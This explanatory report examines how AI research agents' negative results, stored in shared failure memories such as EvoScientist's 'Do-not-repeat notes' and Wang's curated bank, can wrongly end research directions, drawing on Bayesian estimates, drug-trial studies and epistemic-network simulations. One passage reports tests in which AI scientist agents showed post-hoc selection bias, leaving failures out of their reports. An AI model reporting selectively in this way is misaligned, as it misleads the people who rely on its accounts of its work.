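# How AI negative results decide which research directions are abandoned

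## How an AI's negative result can end a line of research

Companies and universities that develop AI now use AI agents for much of their experimental work. These agents are programs that use a language model to plan a task, write code, run it and report the outcome with little human help. Many of their experiments fail. For example, an agent might try a new training method, find that it does no better than the old one, and record the result. Other agents and the people who direct them may read this result before deciding what to try next, so one agent's short note can determine whether anyone returns to the idea, often without a second test.

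A *research direction* is a family of related ideas that an organisation can fund, test and drop as a unit, such as methods for recognising speech in languages with few recordings. A *research portfolio* is all the directions that an organisation or a field pursues at one time. It succeeds or fails as a whole, since one good result can make up for many bad ones. A *negative report* is an agent's statement that an experiment found no effect or no improvement. A *negative verdict* is the decision, based on one or more negative reports, to stop work on a direction.

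Some negative reports are *false negatives*, meaning that the idea does work. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect, which equals one minus the false-negative rate.

### From failed code to failed direction

In March 2026, researchers at Huawei and two Dutch universities presented *EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system in which it is unusually easy to follow how a report leads to a verdict. A researcher agent proposes ideas, an engineer agent writes and runs the code to test them, and an "evolution manager" agent turns the record of each task into notes for later tasks. These notes form a shared failure memory, which later agents read before choosing what to try. It holds promising directions as well as failed attempts.

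The team evaluated the system on thirty queries, one of which was a request for a research proposal on low-resource speech recognition. For a query like this, the researcher agent searches the literature, fetches the two most similar notes from memory, and drafts and revises up to 21 candidate ideas. A tournament of pairwise comparisons ranks the candidates, and the winner becomes a full proposal. The engineer agent then takes the proposal through four stages: a first implementation, the tuning of settings, the proposed method, and ablations, which are runs that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. Each stage allows 12 to 20 attempts. When the code crashes, the agent reads the logs, revises the code and tries again.

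The manager agent now decides whether the proposal failed, which it can conclude in two ways. If the experiments finished, a language model compares the new method with the baselines, the existing methods it has to beat, and records a failure if the new method did worse. Inconclusive results do not count as failures, which is lenient towards new ideas. But the model's instruction sets no minimum margin, so a deficit within the ordinary noise of training could count as a failure.

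A line of research can also end without a negative result. If the engineer agent finds no executable code within its budget, the proposal counts as failed by rule. The agent can run out of attempts because the idea is impossible to build, because the agent misused a software library, or because it needed one more attempt than the budget allowed. The memory still records the direction as unsuccessful, even though no experiment tested the idea.

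This is unlikely to be rare. Lyu and colleagues found that when the engineer agent implemented the proposed method, only 20.33% of attempts ran and produced valid output, or 21.57% after the agent had learned from earlier tasks. If attempts were independent, twelve at the higher rate would all fail about one time in twenty. Attempts at the same proposal face the same obstacles, though, so the real share of proposals that use up all twelve is probably larger. The coding model was Claude-4.5-Haiku, which is small by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model would presumably fail less often, but the rule would treat its remaining failures the same way.

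The manager agent's entry for each failure has a title, a summary, the conditions that triggered the failure, a list of "Do-not-repeat notes" and tags for retrieval. The prompt includes an instruction to name the cause, with implementation and environment among the possible answers, so an attentive reader of the entry could discount a failure caused by a coding problem. But the prompt also includes a question about what in the proposal probably caused the failure, which encourages the agent to blame the idea. The entry also describes a direction, although only one proposal from it failed.

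Suppose a later user asks for a proposal on low-resource machine translation, another of the thirty queries. The memory retrieves notes by text similarity, so it could well return the entry on speech recognition, and the researcher agent would read the warning before drafting anything. The note enters the agent's prompt as advice, so the agent can still try a related idea. Over many tasks, though, such advice can end a research direction without anyone deciding to end it.

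The failure notes appear to help. When the team removed the step that records failed proposals, a language-model judge rated the reduced system's proposals less feasible than the full system's in 63.33% of comparisons and more feasible in 10%. However, the judge only read proposals, and the comparison did not include running the discarded ideas, so it does not measure how many good ones the notes kept out.

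### The chance that a rejected idea works

How much should a single negative report lower anyone's confidence in an idea? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer from three quantities. The prior, *p*, is the probability before the test that the idea works. The power of the test is *w*. The false-positive rate, *a*, is the probability that the test shows an improvement when the idea does not work. After a negative report, the probability that the idea works all the same is

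p(1 − w) / [p(1 − w) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

The numerator is the share of tested ideas that work but fail the test. The denominator adds the share that do not work and fail the test, so it covers every negative report.

If 10% of ideas work and a test has 60% power and a 5% false-positive rate, then out of 1,000 ideas, the test finds 60 of the 100 that work and misses 40. It wrongly passes 45 of the 900 that do not work and rejects the other 855. Of the 895 negative reports, 40 (about 4.5%) are about ideas that work.

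Dropping any one of these ideas is reasonable, because an untested idea has a 10% chance of working, more than twice the chance of one that has just failed. Yet about nine of every 200 rejected ideas would work. At these rates, an organisation has to test about 223 ideas to collect 200 rejections, and about 22 of those 223 work. Rejecting the nine therefore loses about 40% of the ideas that work, even though each decision was reasonable.

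The result depends heavily on the prior and the power, and an organisation may not know either well. With the false-positive rate fixed at 5%, the formula gives these values.

| Power | Chance a rejected idea works (prior 10%) | Working ideas per 200 rejected | Chance a rejected idea works (prior 30%) | Working ideas per 200 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 5 | 8.3% | 17 |
| 60% | 4.5% | 9 | 15.3% | 31 |
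| 20% | 8.6% | 17 | 26.5% | 53 |

In the bottom row, a negative report provides little information, lowering an idea's probability only from 10% to 8.6%. If power fell to the false-positive rate, the report would not change the probability at all.

Automated research could well have low power, because its power depends on programming as well as statistics. If a system records coding failures as failed ideas, its power is the chance that the agent builds an idea correctly multiplied by the chance that the experiment then detects a real effect. An agent that builds 70% of proposals correctly and detects 85% of the real effects has a power of about 60%, as in the worked example. If it builds only 25% correctly, power drops to about 21%, even with the same detection rate. Choosing the right row of the table therefore requires measuring how often agents wrongly report failure.

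The formula also applies to a single idea, whereas a negative verdict closes a whole direction. If a direction has ten ideas, each with an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65%. After one negative report like the one in the example, it is still about 63%. In practice, ideas within a direction often share an assumption, and a failure that shows the assumption is false should count against all of them, but a crash in the code doesn't show that. An agent that records one failed proposal as a negative result for the whole direction is claiming much more than its experiment supports, unless it can explain why the failure should count against the other ideas.

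### How much research agents now do

The number of these reports depends on how much experimental work agents do. Most available figures come from the developers, who choose what to measure and also sell the agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports that in October agents completed, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. By OpenAI's count, each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). OpenAI warned that success rates may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they delegate.

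Success rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but in only 35% of assignments to launch one. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that they failed at about three quarters of tasks involving complex code for inference, the software that runs a finished model. An idea that needs such code would get a weak test if the agent worked alone and its failures were recorded as evidence against the idea.

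Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported comparable figures in a stock-market filing. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and staff increasingly use it to run experiments, according to the description of the filing in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. However, the filing does not define a "contribution", and Anthropic says that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

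Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported on another Anthropic index, which is more relevant to research. By that measure, Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

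People still decide which results to act on, at least formally. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) stated that people still "judge which ideas and results to pursue". But they rely on what agents tell them and have little time to check it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* described an Anthropic study in which agents' work hours overtook human work hours in March 2026 and human attention had become a major limit. Anthropic uses automated systems to monitor its agents. These flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to a person. According to Mint, the monitoring is meant to catch threats and worrying patterns of behaviour, so it would probably not flag an honest but mistaken note that a training method does not work.

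Outsiders often have trouble checking an AI's negative result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without a trace, it is hard to tell afterward whether the idea failed or was badly implemented.

None of these sources counts negative reports, so the total is unknown. At the worked example's rate, 10,000 rejected ideas would include about 450 that work. If many agents make the same mistake, those 450 may be concentrated in a few directions, and those directions may disappear from the portfolio altogether.

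There are three main views of what an organisation should do about this. The first is to share negative reports and act on them, on the grounds that most are right and that repeating failures wastes money that could fund new ideas. The second is to keep the research portfolio diverse despite these reports, for example by letting some groups of agents work without seeing what others have rejected. The third is to act on the reports provisionally. The organisation would stop work on a rejected direction but keep a small budget for it, re-test the result independently, or give the verdict an expiry date.

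## The case for sharing negative results and acting on them

The first reason to share negative results is to avoid repeating failed experiments. When a team keeps a failure to itself, the next team with the same idea has to run the whole experiment again. AI agents add to this repetition because they run so many experiments, but they could also help reduce it. Writing up a failure takes a human researcher time and earns little credit, whereas an agent can do it after every run and doesn't need credit.

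In the earlier worked example, 1,000 tests produced 895 negative reports. If agents with no shared memory tested all 895 rejected ideas again, with 60% power, they would find about 24 of the 40 that work. If they spent the same 895 tests on new ideas, 10% of which work, they would find about 54. Repeating the tests would find more only if fewer than 4.5% of new ideas worked. The figure of 24 is also probably too high, because it assumes that the second test does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

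### What hidden failures cost

Companies have a reason to hide their failures, because a rival stuck on a dead end is not competing with them elsewhere. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) models this problem with two firms. Both start on a risky line of research that may lead to a large prize or to nothing, and either can switch to a safe line with a smaller but certain prize. Only successes become public, for example through patents. A firm that finds a dead end quietly moves to the safe line, while its rival carries on with research that cannot succeed.

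Secrecy also leads firms to abandon good research. The longer a firm hears nothing from its rival, the more likely it seems that the rival has found a dead end and stopped. The less productive firm eventually gives up on the risky line of research, even if it is good and neither firm has learned anything about it.

In a 2013 working-paper version, Akcigit and Liu illustrated the model with figures based on industry reports about drug development. A risky line had about a one-in-six chance of being good. The two firms together spent 14.9 years of research on risky lines for each successful drug, and each drug cost $499 million. If they had shared everything they found, those figures would have been 11 years and $382 million. Secrecy destroyed 12–13% of the value the firms could have created together, nearly all of it because they repeated each other's dead ends. The loss was about as large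 when the safe prize was worth only one dollar more than its cost, because even a dollar of profit gives a firm a reason to stay silent.

An organisation that runs its own agents does not have this conflict of interest. Its agents are not competing for the prize, so it can share every dead end with little effort beyond keeping records. Separate companies still have a reason to keep their dead ends secret. Akcigit and Liu propose a mediator through which a firm would pay its rival for reporting a dead end.

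The saving in the model depends on the assumption that a firm is always right when it finds a dead end, so any further work on that line is wasted. This assumption is unlikely to hold for AI agents. If the finding could be wrong, some of the rival's work would serve as a second test, and sharing would save less.

### What drug companies do after a rival's failure

Drug companies have to disclose much of what they test in patients, so their rivals usually learn when a project fails. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, used these disclosures to measure how companies respond to competitors' failures. The study followed about 10,600 projects between 1997 and 2014, each testing one drug for one disease in phase II trials, which are typically the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger compared how often companies stopped projects in the two quarters after a competitor's failure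 with how often they stopped projects of the same age, for the same disease, when no competitor had recently failed.

The response depended on how similar the failed drug was to the company's own. If the failed drug treated the same disease by the same biological mechanism, companies became 109% more likely to stop their project. If it shared the mechanism but not the disease, the increase was 17%. Failures of drugs with a different mechanism had no clear effect on average. Companies stopped only about 1.2% of projects in a typical quarter, so they continued most projects even after the most relevant failures.

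Krieger found effects of a similar size among projects early in phase II, most of which were too young to have finished their own trials. This makes it less likely that similar projects simply fail at around the same time for the same reasons. Some companies have also given a competitor's failure as their reason for stopping. In 2018, for example, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial after Incyte announced that its cancer drug, which had the same mechanism, had failed.

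Krieger roughly estimated that learning from competitors' failures led to 129 additional terminations and redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. Companies with a lot of money at stake evidently treat others' failures as useful information. But Krieger could not tell whether the additional terminations were wise, and warned that companies following the same signals may herd into or out of a field, leaving too little variety in research.

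### Failures missing from the published record

Outside drug trials, failures are much harder to find. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, analysed about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024. In the articles that used statistics, fewer than 2% of abstracts reported only null findings, while over 90% highlighted significant results.

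AI research agents learn from this literature and search it for ideas. Chauhan, in *Dead Science Walking*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, calls the distortion the "null result gap" and estimates it at 0.60 in drug discovery, 0.56 in psychology and 0.35 in cancer biology, with higher values meaning that positive results are more over-represented. The distortion can grow as an AI system retrieves papers, generates hypotheses from them and evaluates its own output. Chauhan estimates that these steps together multiply it by 2.18. That factor comes from first-order estimates, so it is less convincing than the general point that an agent whose sources mostly report successes cannot easily identify which obvious ideas have already been tried. Chauhan therefore proposes databases of null results for training these systems.

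Agents will not necessarily report negative results unless told to. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes tests of two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, that found post-hoc selection bias, among other problems. This bias means choosing what to report after seeing the results. These systems can leave out failures even though they have no careers to protect. An organisation that wants a full record has to design for it, perhaps by having an agent that did not run the experiment keep the record.

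### An agent that records failures

Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, built a system that records failed experiments in a shared bank. A research agent proposes and runs an experiment. If the experiment fails, a separate curator agent reads the code, the output and any notes, and writes a short record for the bank. The curator sees only these materials, so it is less exposed to the first agent's account of how close it came to succeeding.

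The curator cannot simply describe the failure in its own words. It has to classify it by choosing from fixed lists.

| Field | What the curator decides | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Where the failure arose | Implementation, communication or method; for the equation tasks below, also hypothesis or measurement |
| Scope | How widely the failure applies | Local, limited to certain conditions, or general |
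| Degree | What the evidence amounts to | Contradicted, partial, inconclusive, unstable, driven by an artefact, or overclaimed |
| Action | What a later agent should do | Retry, change the method, narrow the claim, or abandon the route |

Another field rates the risk, from a minor omission to false progress. The curator also explains why the attempt failed and recommends an alternative. If several attempts at the same task fail, it can combine them into one "deep" record that describes what they had in common.

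This classification could prevent some errors that EvoScientist can make, because EvoScientist counts a proposal as failed if the agent cannot produce working code in time. Wang's curator can label that an implementation failure and recommend another try.

Before its next experiment, the research agent must mark each record as adopted or rejected and give a reason that refers to the specific failure, so it can disagree with a record but not ignore it. People can revise the records at any point. Wang's goal is for a project to try each failed route only once.

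### How much the records helped

Wang first tested the system on 38 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, a set of programming problems taken from published scientific work. A program checked every answer. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The conditions differed in what the agents saw about earlier failures.

| What the agent saw | Tasks passed (of 38) | Pass rate | Median tokens per task, all steps |
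|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first attempt) | 12 | 31.6% | – |
| Nothing (plain retry) | 12 | 31.6% | – |
| One record of a failed attempt | 14 | 36.8% | 53,000 |
| Raw code and errors, up to three rounds (self-debugging) | 17 | 44.7% | 56,000 |
| One deep record of three failed rounds | 18 | 47.4% | 101,000 |

One of the tasks, predicting one person's brain signals from another's, shows how a record can help. In three rounds of self-debugging, the agent tried three versions of the same kind of neural network, and each ran out of time. Working from the raw error messages, it kept adjusting a method that was too slow. The curator's record identified computing time as the common cause and recommended a simple linear regression, which led the next agent to switch methods and pass the task.

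The overall differences are small, though. Agents passed 14 tasks with a single record and 12 with a plain retry. If only two tasks changed and the record had no effect, both would change in its favour one time in four. The deep record beat self-debugging by one task, but the agent that read it came after three failed rounds and so had an additional attempt. A fourth round of self-debugging might have done as well.

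Wang's claim that the records save tokens refers only to the size of the note that the next agent reads, which was 28% smaller for the deep record than for self-debugging. The whole process, including producing the note, used nearly twice as many tokens. An organisation would make up for those extra tokens only if other agents used the record again.

Wang's second test did involve reuse. It used a recently introduced pair of equations that describe how waves interact with a current. The equations had no standard numerical treatment, so an agent could not look up the answer. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 first ran practice experiments on these equations and simpler related ones, which produced a bank of 43 negative and 15 positive records. Other agents then attempted three new tasks, with up to three rounds for each. They solved none without the bank, one with only the positive records,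 and all three with the negative records, whether or not they also had the positive ones.

Three tasks are a very small sample. If the negative records made no difference and three of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three successes would still fall among the runs with the records one time in twenty. The perfect score with the full bank makes luck a less likely explanation, but it came from the same three tasks.

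It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from knowing what fails. In the task where a wave meets a steep front, the "negative" record contained both a warning and a recommended setting, which the agent noted had already worked on exactly the same front. This hardly matters to an organisation that wants more successes, but it makes the result weaker evidence for a memory that lists only failures. The result also provides little information about whether agents should drop whole directions.

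### How far one failure applies

The scope field addresses the risk, described in the previous section, that a system treats one failed proposal as evidence against an entire direction. In the brain-signal task, the neural networks failed because they were too slow on an ordinary processor, but they might have worked on faster hardware. If the curator marked this failure as local rather than general, the method would stay open to agents with more computing power instead of being discouraged for every agent.

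Limits of this kind proved useful in the wave experiments. Numerical methods for wave equations often add a little artificial smoothing to keep the calculation stable. One record gave a safe amount for smooth waves, and another showed that a steep front needed about 13 orders of magnitude more. An agent working on a steep front read both records, rejected the first as irrelevant and passed the task.

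Drug companies appear to make a similar judgement when they respond much more strongly to failures in the same disease. But they have years of experience with their own drug, whereas Wang's curator often has to judge how general a failure is from a single attempt.

The judgement became harder when Wang moved the bank to a different pair of equations. Agents without a bank solved none of the four new tasks, and agents with the old bank solved two. On a third task, the old records led the agent to use a type of method that had worked before but didn't suit the new equations. Agents without a bank also failed this task, so the old bank did no worse on it than having none. Agents with records from practice experiments on the new equations solved three of the four tasks, including this one.

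A scope label describes where a failure applies, but it doesn't establish that the failure was real. If a programming error made a good method look bad and the curator missed the error, the record could have a carefully chosen scope and still be false. The label also doesn't set an expiry date, after which the record would no longer count without a new test.

### Correcting a record that is wrong

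Some records will be false, and there is little evidence on how well these systems recover from them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or giving it up. It calls validation "the missing gate" and rollback, the ability to undo the effects of a bad memory, "the rarest capability". The survey covers agent memory in general, but it suggests that few people have tested whether agents can recover from a false record of failure.

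*Always-On Agents* points out that an organisation that deletes a false record may also have to undo whatever agents derived from it and the decisions it affected. This is especially difficult for a negative report, because its main effect is to prevent work. An agent that reads that a method has failed may propose something else, and nobody will know what it would have proposed otherwise.

Wang's system has part of what an organisation would need to trace the effects of a false record. In the equation experiments, each proposal lists the records the agent used and those it rejected, so someone who discovers a false record could find the experiments that relied on it and reconsider them. But this search would miss any idea that an agent dropped before writing a proposal.

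Requiring agents to adopt or reject each record should also catch some errors, but it is unclear how many because Wang's comparisons did not include deliberately false records. Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could add false reports of failure to a bank, count how often agents reject them, then correct the records and see whether later agents return to the abandoned methods.

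Supporters of sharing answer this objection by pointing out that researchers already act on failures they have never verified, when colleagues tell them that someone tried an idea and it did not work. Such advice rarely comes with the code or a stated scope, and nobody can correct it in one place. A written record is easier to challenge. This is a strong argument for writing failures down, but a weaker one for abandoning a direction because of a record that nobody has checked.

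## The case that shared negative results lock in mistakes

Without deliberate checks, a false negative is more likely to go uncorrected than a false positive. When an agent reports that a new training method works, other agents and researchers adopt it and build on it. If the method does nothing, some of that later work will disappoint, and someone will probably look for the reason. When an agent reports that a method does not work, nobody builds on it, so nobody runs the experiments that could show the report was wrong.

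False negatives also take more tests to find than false positives. In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, 45 of the 105 positive results were false, as were 40 of the 895 negative ones. Repeating the 105 positive tests would expose about 43 false positives, or one for every two or three tests. About 24 of the 60 working ideas would also fail the repeat, so a careful organisation would not drop an idea after one failed repeat. Repeating the 895 negative tests would recover only about 24 of the 40 working ideas that were missed, or one for every 37 tests. An organisation that spends its checking budget where it finds the most errors will therefore repeat its positive tests rather than its negative ones.

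Medicine has a well-known example. From the 1870s, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused stomach ulcers, and several researchers reported seeing bacteria in the stomach. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that the earlier sightings were contamination. But his stain shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Most researchers then gave up on bacteria and concentrated on stomach acid. In 1979, 25 years after Palmer's study, the pathologist Robin Warren saw the bacteria with a different stain. He and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that the bacteria cause ulcers.

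Palmer's study was convincing because it was large, but every biopsy depended on the same staining method, so a thousand more patients would not have helped. This case doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, because historians can only describe the false negatives that someone eventually corrected.

### An agent that gives up too soon

The same thing can happen to an agent that draws correct conclusions from its evidence. Suppose an agent can use a known method that succeeds half the time, or a new one that succeeds 60% of the time, but it doesn't know the new method's success rate. It starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After *s* successes in *n* trials, its estimate of the rate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It keeps trying the new method while this estimate is at least one half, and otherwise returns to the known method for good.

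The estimate falls below one half as soon as failures outnumber successes. Let *x* be the probability that this ever happens. The first trial fails with probability 0.4, and the agent quits at once. If the first trial succeeds, failures have to make up one more step before the agent is back where it started, and then another before it quits. Each step has probability *x*, so

x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solutions are 2/3 and 1. The smaller one applies because a method that succeeds 60% of the time accumulates a surplus of successes in the long run, so some agents never quit. The agent therefore abandons the better method two times out of three. In 40% of all cases, it does so after a single trial.

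If the new method succeeded only 40% of the time, failures would always outnumber successes eventually, and the agent would quit after five trials on average. Underrating the method is the error that lasts, because the agent stops collecting evidence, whereas an agent that overrates it keeps collecting the evidence that corrects the mistake. Researchers who study organisations call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

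Reading the agent's log would not reveal the mistake, because an agent that quits has always recorded exactly one more failure than successes, whether the method's true success rate is 60% or 40%. If the two rates were equally likely at the start, 40% of the abandoned methods would be ones that succeed 60% of the time.

This agent is short-sighted because it ignores what it could learn from another trial. A more patient agent would continue longer and make the mistake less often. But even an agent that weighs future gains perfectly will sometimes permanently abandon the better method if it values later successes somewhat less than immediate ones, a result economists call incomplete learning.

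### Ten agents with the same choice

With ten agents, the outcome depends on what they share. If they work separately, each still abandons the better method with probability 2/3, so on average six or seven quit. The probability that all ten quit is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. Any remaining agents keep using the new method, learn that it is better, and can tell the others later.

Now suppose the ten agents pool their results. Each makes one trial per round, and all of them update on all ten results. They all quit after the first round if fewer than five of the ten trials succeed, which has a probability of about 17%. They can also quit in later rounds, which raises the total probability to about 27%. Each agent is now much less likely to abandon the better method than it would be alone. But if they do abandon it, they all do so at once, and no agent is left to discover the mistake.

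A shared failure memory can lead to a worse arrangement than either of these. If one agent tries the new method and the other nine accept its conclusion, the group loses the better method two times out of three. The table compares these arrangements with one in which the agents pool their results but decide only after every 100 trials.

| How the ten agents work | Chance that all drop the better method (60%) | Average share of agents that drop it | Average trials before all drop a worse method (40%) |
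|---|---|---|---|
| One tests, nine follow its verdict | 67% | 67% | 5 |
| All test separately | 1.7% | 67% | 50 |
| Pool results, decide after every 10 trials | 27% | 27% | 19 |
| Pool results, decide after every 100 trials | 1.8% | 1.8% | 103 |

The last row shows that the harm comes from agents all acting at once on little evidence, not from sharing itself. Agents that share everything but wait for more evidence lose the better method about as rarely as a group working separately, and nearly every individual agent also gets the right answer.

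Waiting loses successes when the new method is worse. Compared with deciding after every 10 trials, it takes 84 more trials to drop a method that succeeds 40% of the time, and each trial loses a tenth of a success on average, for a total of about eight. Dropping a 60% method loses a tenth of a success every time someone would have used it later. If good and bad new methods are equally common, the gains from waiting match the losses once the organisation expects to use the result about 330 times. If only one new method in ten is good, that takes about 3,000 uses. The case for acting quickly is therefore good where few ideas work and a success would have limited use, but much weaker for a training method that a company might use in every later model.

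EvoScientist's failure notes are closest to the first row. However, 67% is not an estimate for that system, because its notes are only advice and the first agent may have made many attempts. Wang's more detailed records also describe one agent's failure rather than a pool of independent trials.

### Why a well-informed community can drop the better theory

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in human researchers. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes four medical researchers choosing between an established treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is more promising, so only the last two test the new one.

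Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each test had a 40% chance of this result if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. After all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody now favours the new treatment, so nobody tests it again. More work on the established treatment won't reveal the mistake, because doctors already know how well it performs. The chance of losing the better treatment this way was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56% and she would have run another test.

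Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each simulated researcher starts with a random belief, works on the method that looks better, and updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. A run ends when everyone has returned to the old method, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

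Researchers arranged in a ring saw only two colleagues' results, while in the complete network everyone saw all the results. Those in the ring settled on the better method more often but took much longer. Zollman also simulated every possible network of three to six researchers and again found that networks with fewer connections were generally slower but more reliable.

In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results misleads a few researchers while the others carry on. Zollman looked at groups of six in which only one researcher was still testing the better method. In the complete network, where everyone sees everyone else's results, that researcher was almost three times as likely to give up in the next round as in the most reliable sparse network. When the old method was the better one, every network eventually reached the right answer, and more connections got it there faster.

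### When limiting communication helps

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that this benefit, which they call the Zollman effect, is limited to hard problems. They repeated the simulations with a much wider range of settings, and also tested some settings of Zollman's 2010 version, which gave researchers more finely graded beliefs. In the original simulations, the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

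Larger groups also gained less from limited communication. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference between methods, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network. Smaller batches of trials increased the ring's advantage. Limited communication therefore helps when the methods are nearly equal, the researchers are few and each batch of evidence is small. Otherwise it mostly wastes time, although Rosenstock and colleagues never found that it made the final answer less accurate in these models.

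They also point out that restricting information is odd just when good information is scarce. Researchers could instead share everything and demand more data before rejecting a theory, as in the last row of the table above, or some of them could keep investigating a theory that looks worse. In all the models they discussed, a community needs a period in which its members pursue different theories. Limiting communication is one way to create that period.

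As Rosenstock and colleagues describe the model in Kummerfeld and Zollman's *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (2016), eight simulated researchers usually choose whichever of two methods has the better average result so far, but occasionally try the other. They did better in a ring when they explored only 5% of the time, but better in a complete network when they explored 35% of the time, presumably because evidence about the neglected method kept arriving and everyone could use it. Both differences shrank when the better method was easier to recognise. Kummerfeld and Zollman concluded that in some situations, science would produce better results if institutions actively encouraged unpopular, risky work. One way to do this would be an exploration floor, a small budget that an organisation reserves for directions it has rejected.

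Later models also suggest that cutting communication is rarely the only way to keep researchers from settling on a bad theory too early. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared it with changes in community size, the strength of initial beliefs, how researchers learn and the weak ties between groups, and found that it was only one of several remedies.

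Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*, found no benefit from limiting communication. When their simulated scientists meet evidence against a hypothesis, they look for an argument that could defend it before dropping it, and they change theories only when a rival has clearly more defended hypotheses. Groups that shared more information were usually at least as successful and sometimes faster, while groups that shared nothing with each other did worst. However, the standard of success was easier to meet than Zollman's, because a run counted as a success if no other theory had more supporters than the best one, even if the community did not agree.

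The difference between these models matters for how agents use failure records. If an agent reads "this method failed" as a problem to solve, as Borg's scientists would, sharing the record could help the idea survive. EvoScientist's "Do-not-repeat notes" instead encourage agents to avoid the method, and give them a reason beyond the evidence to follow the group. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added a pressure to conform to Zollman's model by rewarding simulated scientists for acting like their neighbours. The scientists still shared all their data, but conformity generally made the community less likely to agree on the truth.

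### Do AI agents work on problems of this kind?

Automated research plausibly meets two of the conditions under which the Zollman effect appears. A new training method may improve a model by only about as much as results ordinarily vary between runs. Each idea may also be tested only once, or a few times by the same agent, which yields very little evidence.

Large groups were reliable in the simulations because many researchers collected their own evidence about the same method. When agents use a shared failure memory to avoid repeating work, one of them collects the evidence and the others read about it. Reliability then depends on how many agents test an idea before the group drops it, and that could be one, even though Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents running at once on one platform. Instances of the same model may also make the same mistakes, in which case ten tests could provide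 much less evidence than ten independent ones.

Another reason to be cautious about the reassuring results is that the simulations model only bad luck, which more data can correct. In them, a much better method is easy to recognise because its successes soon stand out from chance. But if an agent implements the idea incorrectly, a serious bug can hide even a very large improvement, and repeating the test with the same faulty code would only make the false result more convincing. Wrong negative verdicts from AI agents may often have causes like this, which more data of the same kind would not correct.

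However, the simulations probably exaggerate how final a rejection is. In Zollman's model, work on the old method provides no information about the new one. Real research directions overlap, so an agent working on one problem may find evidence that an abandoned method is worth trying again. A direction that one company abandons may well continue at another, since companies do not share all their records. Krieger also found that drug companies continued most of their projects even after a close competitor's failure.

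### Keeping the rejected theory in view

Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, asked whether it matters how agents store a theory they no longer favour. Their "pluralist" agents keep two rival theories, make predictions from each, and track how well each has predicted the evidence. Their "monist" agents combine everything they learn into a single set of estimates. The rival theories were simplified versions of two eighteenth-century accounts of burning, one in which a burning substance releases phlogiston and loses mass, and one in which it takes up oxygen and gains mass.

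In one 600-round simulation, 24 pluralist agents first saw 80 rounds of evidence that favoured phlogiston. The evidence then changed to favour oxygen, but only four agents could see the change clearly. The other 20 received very weak signals of it. When agents told each other which theory they favoured, the 20 moved almost completely to oxygen. When agents shared only what each theory predicted, or shared nothing, the 20 had not completed the move by the end.

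A second experiment divided 16 agents into two groups, one measuring gas and the other mass. Oxygen was the better theory throughout, but the gas group favoured phlogiston when agents did not share their preferences. When they did, both groups chose oxygen.

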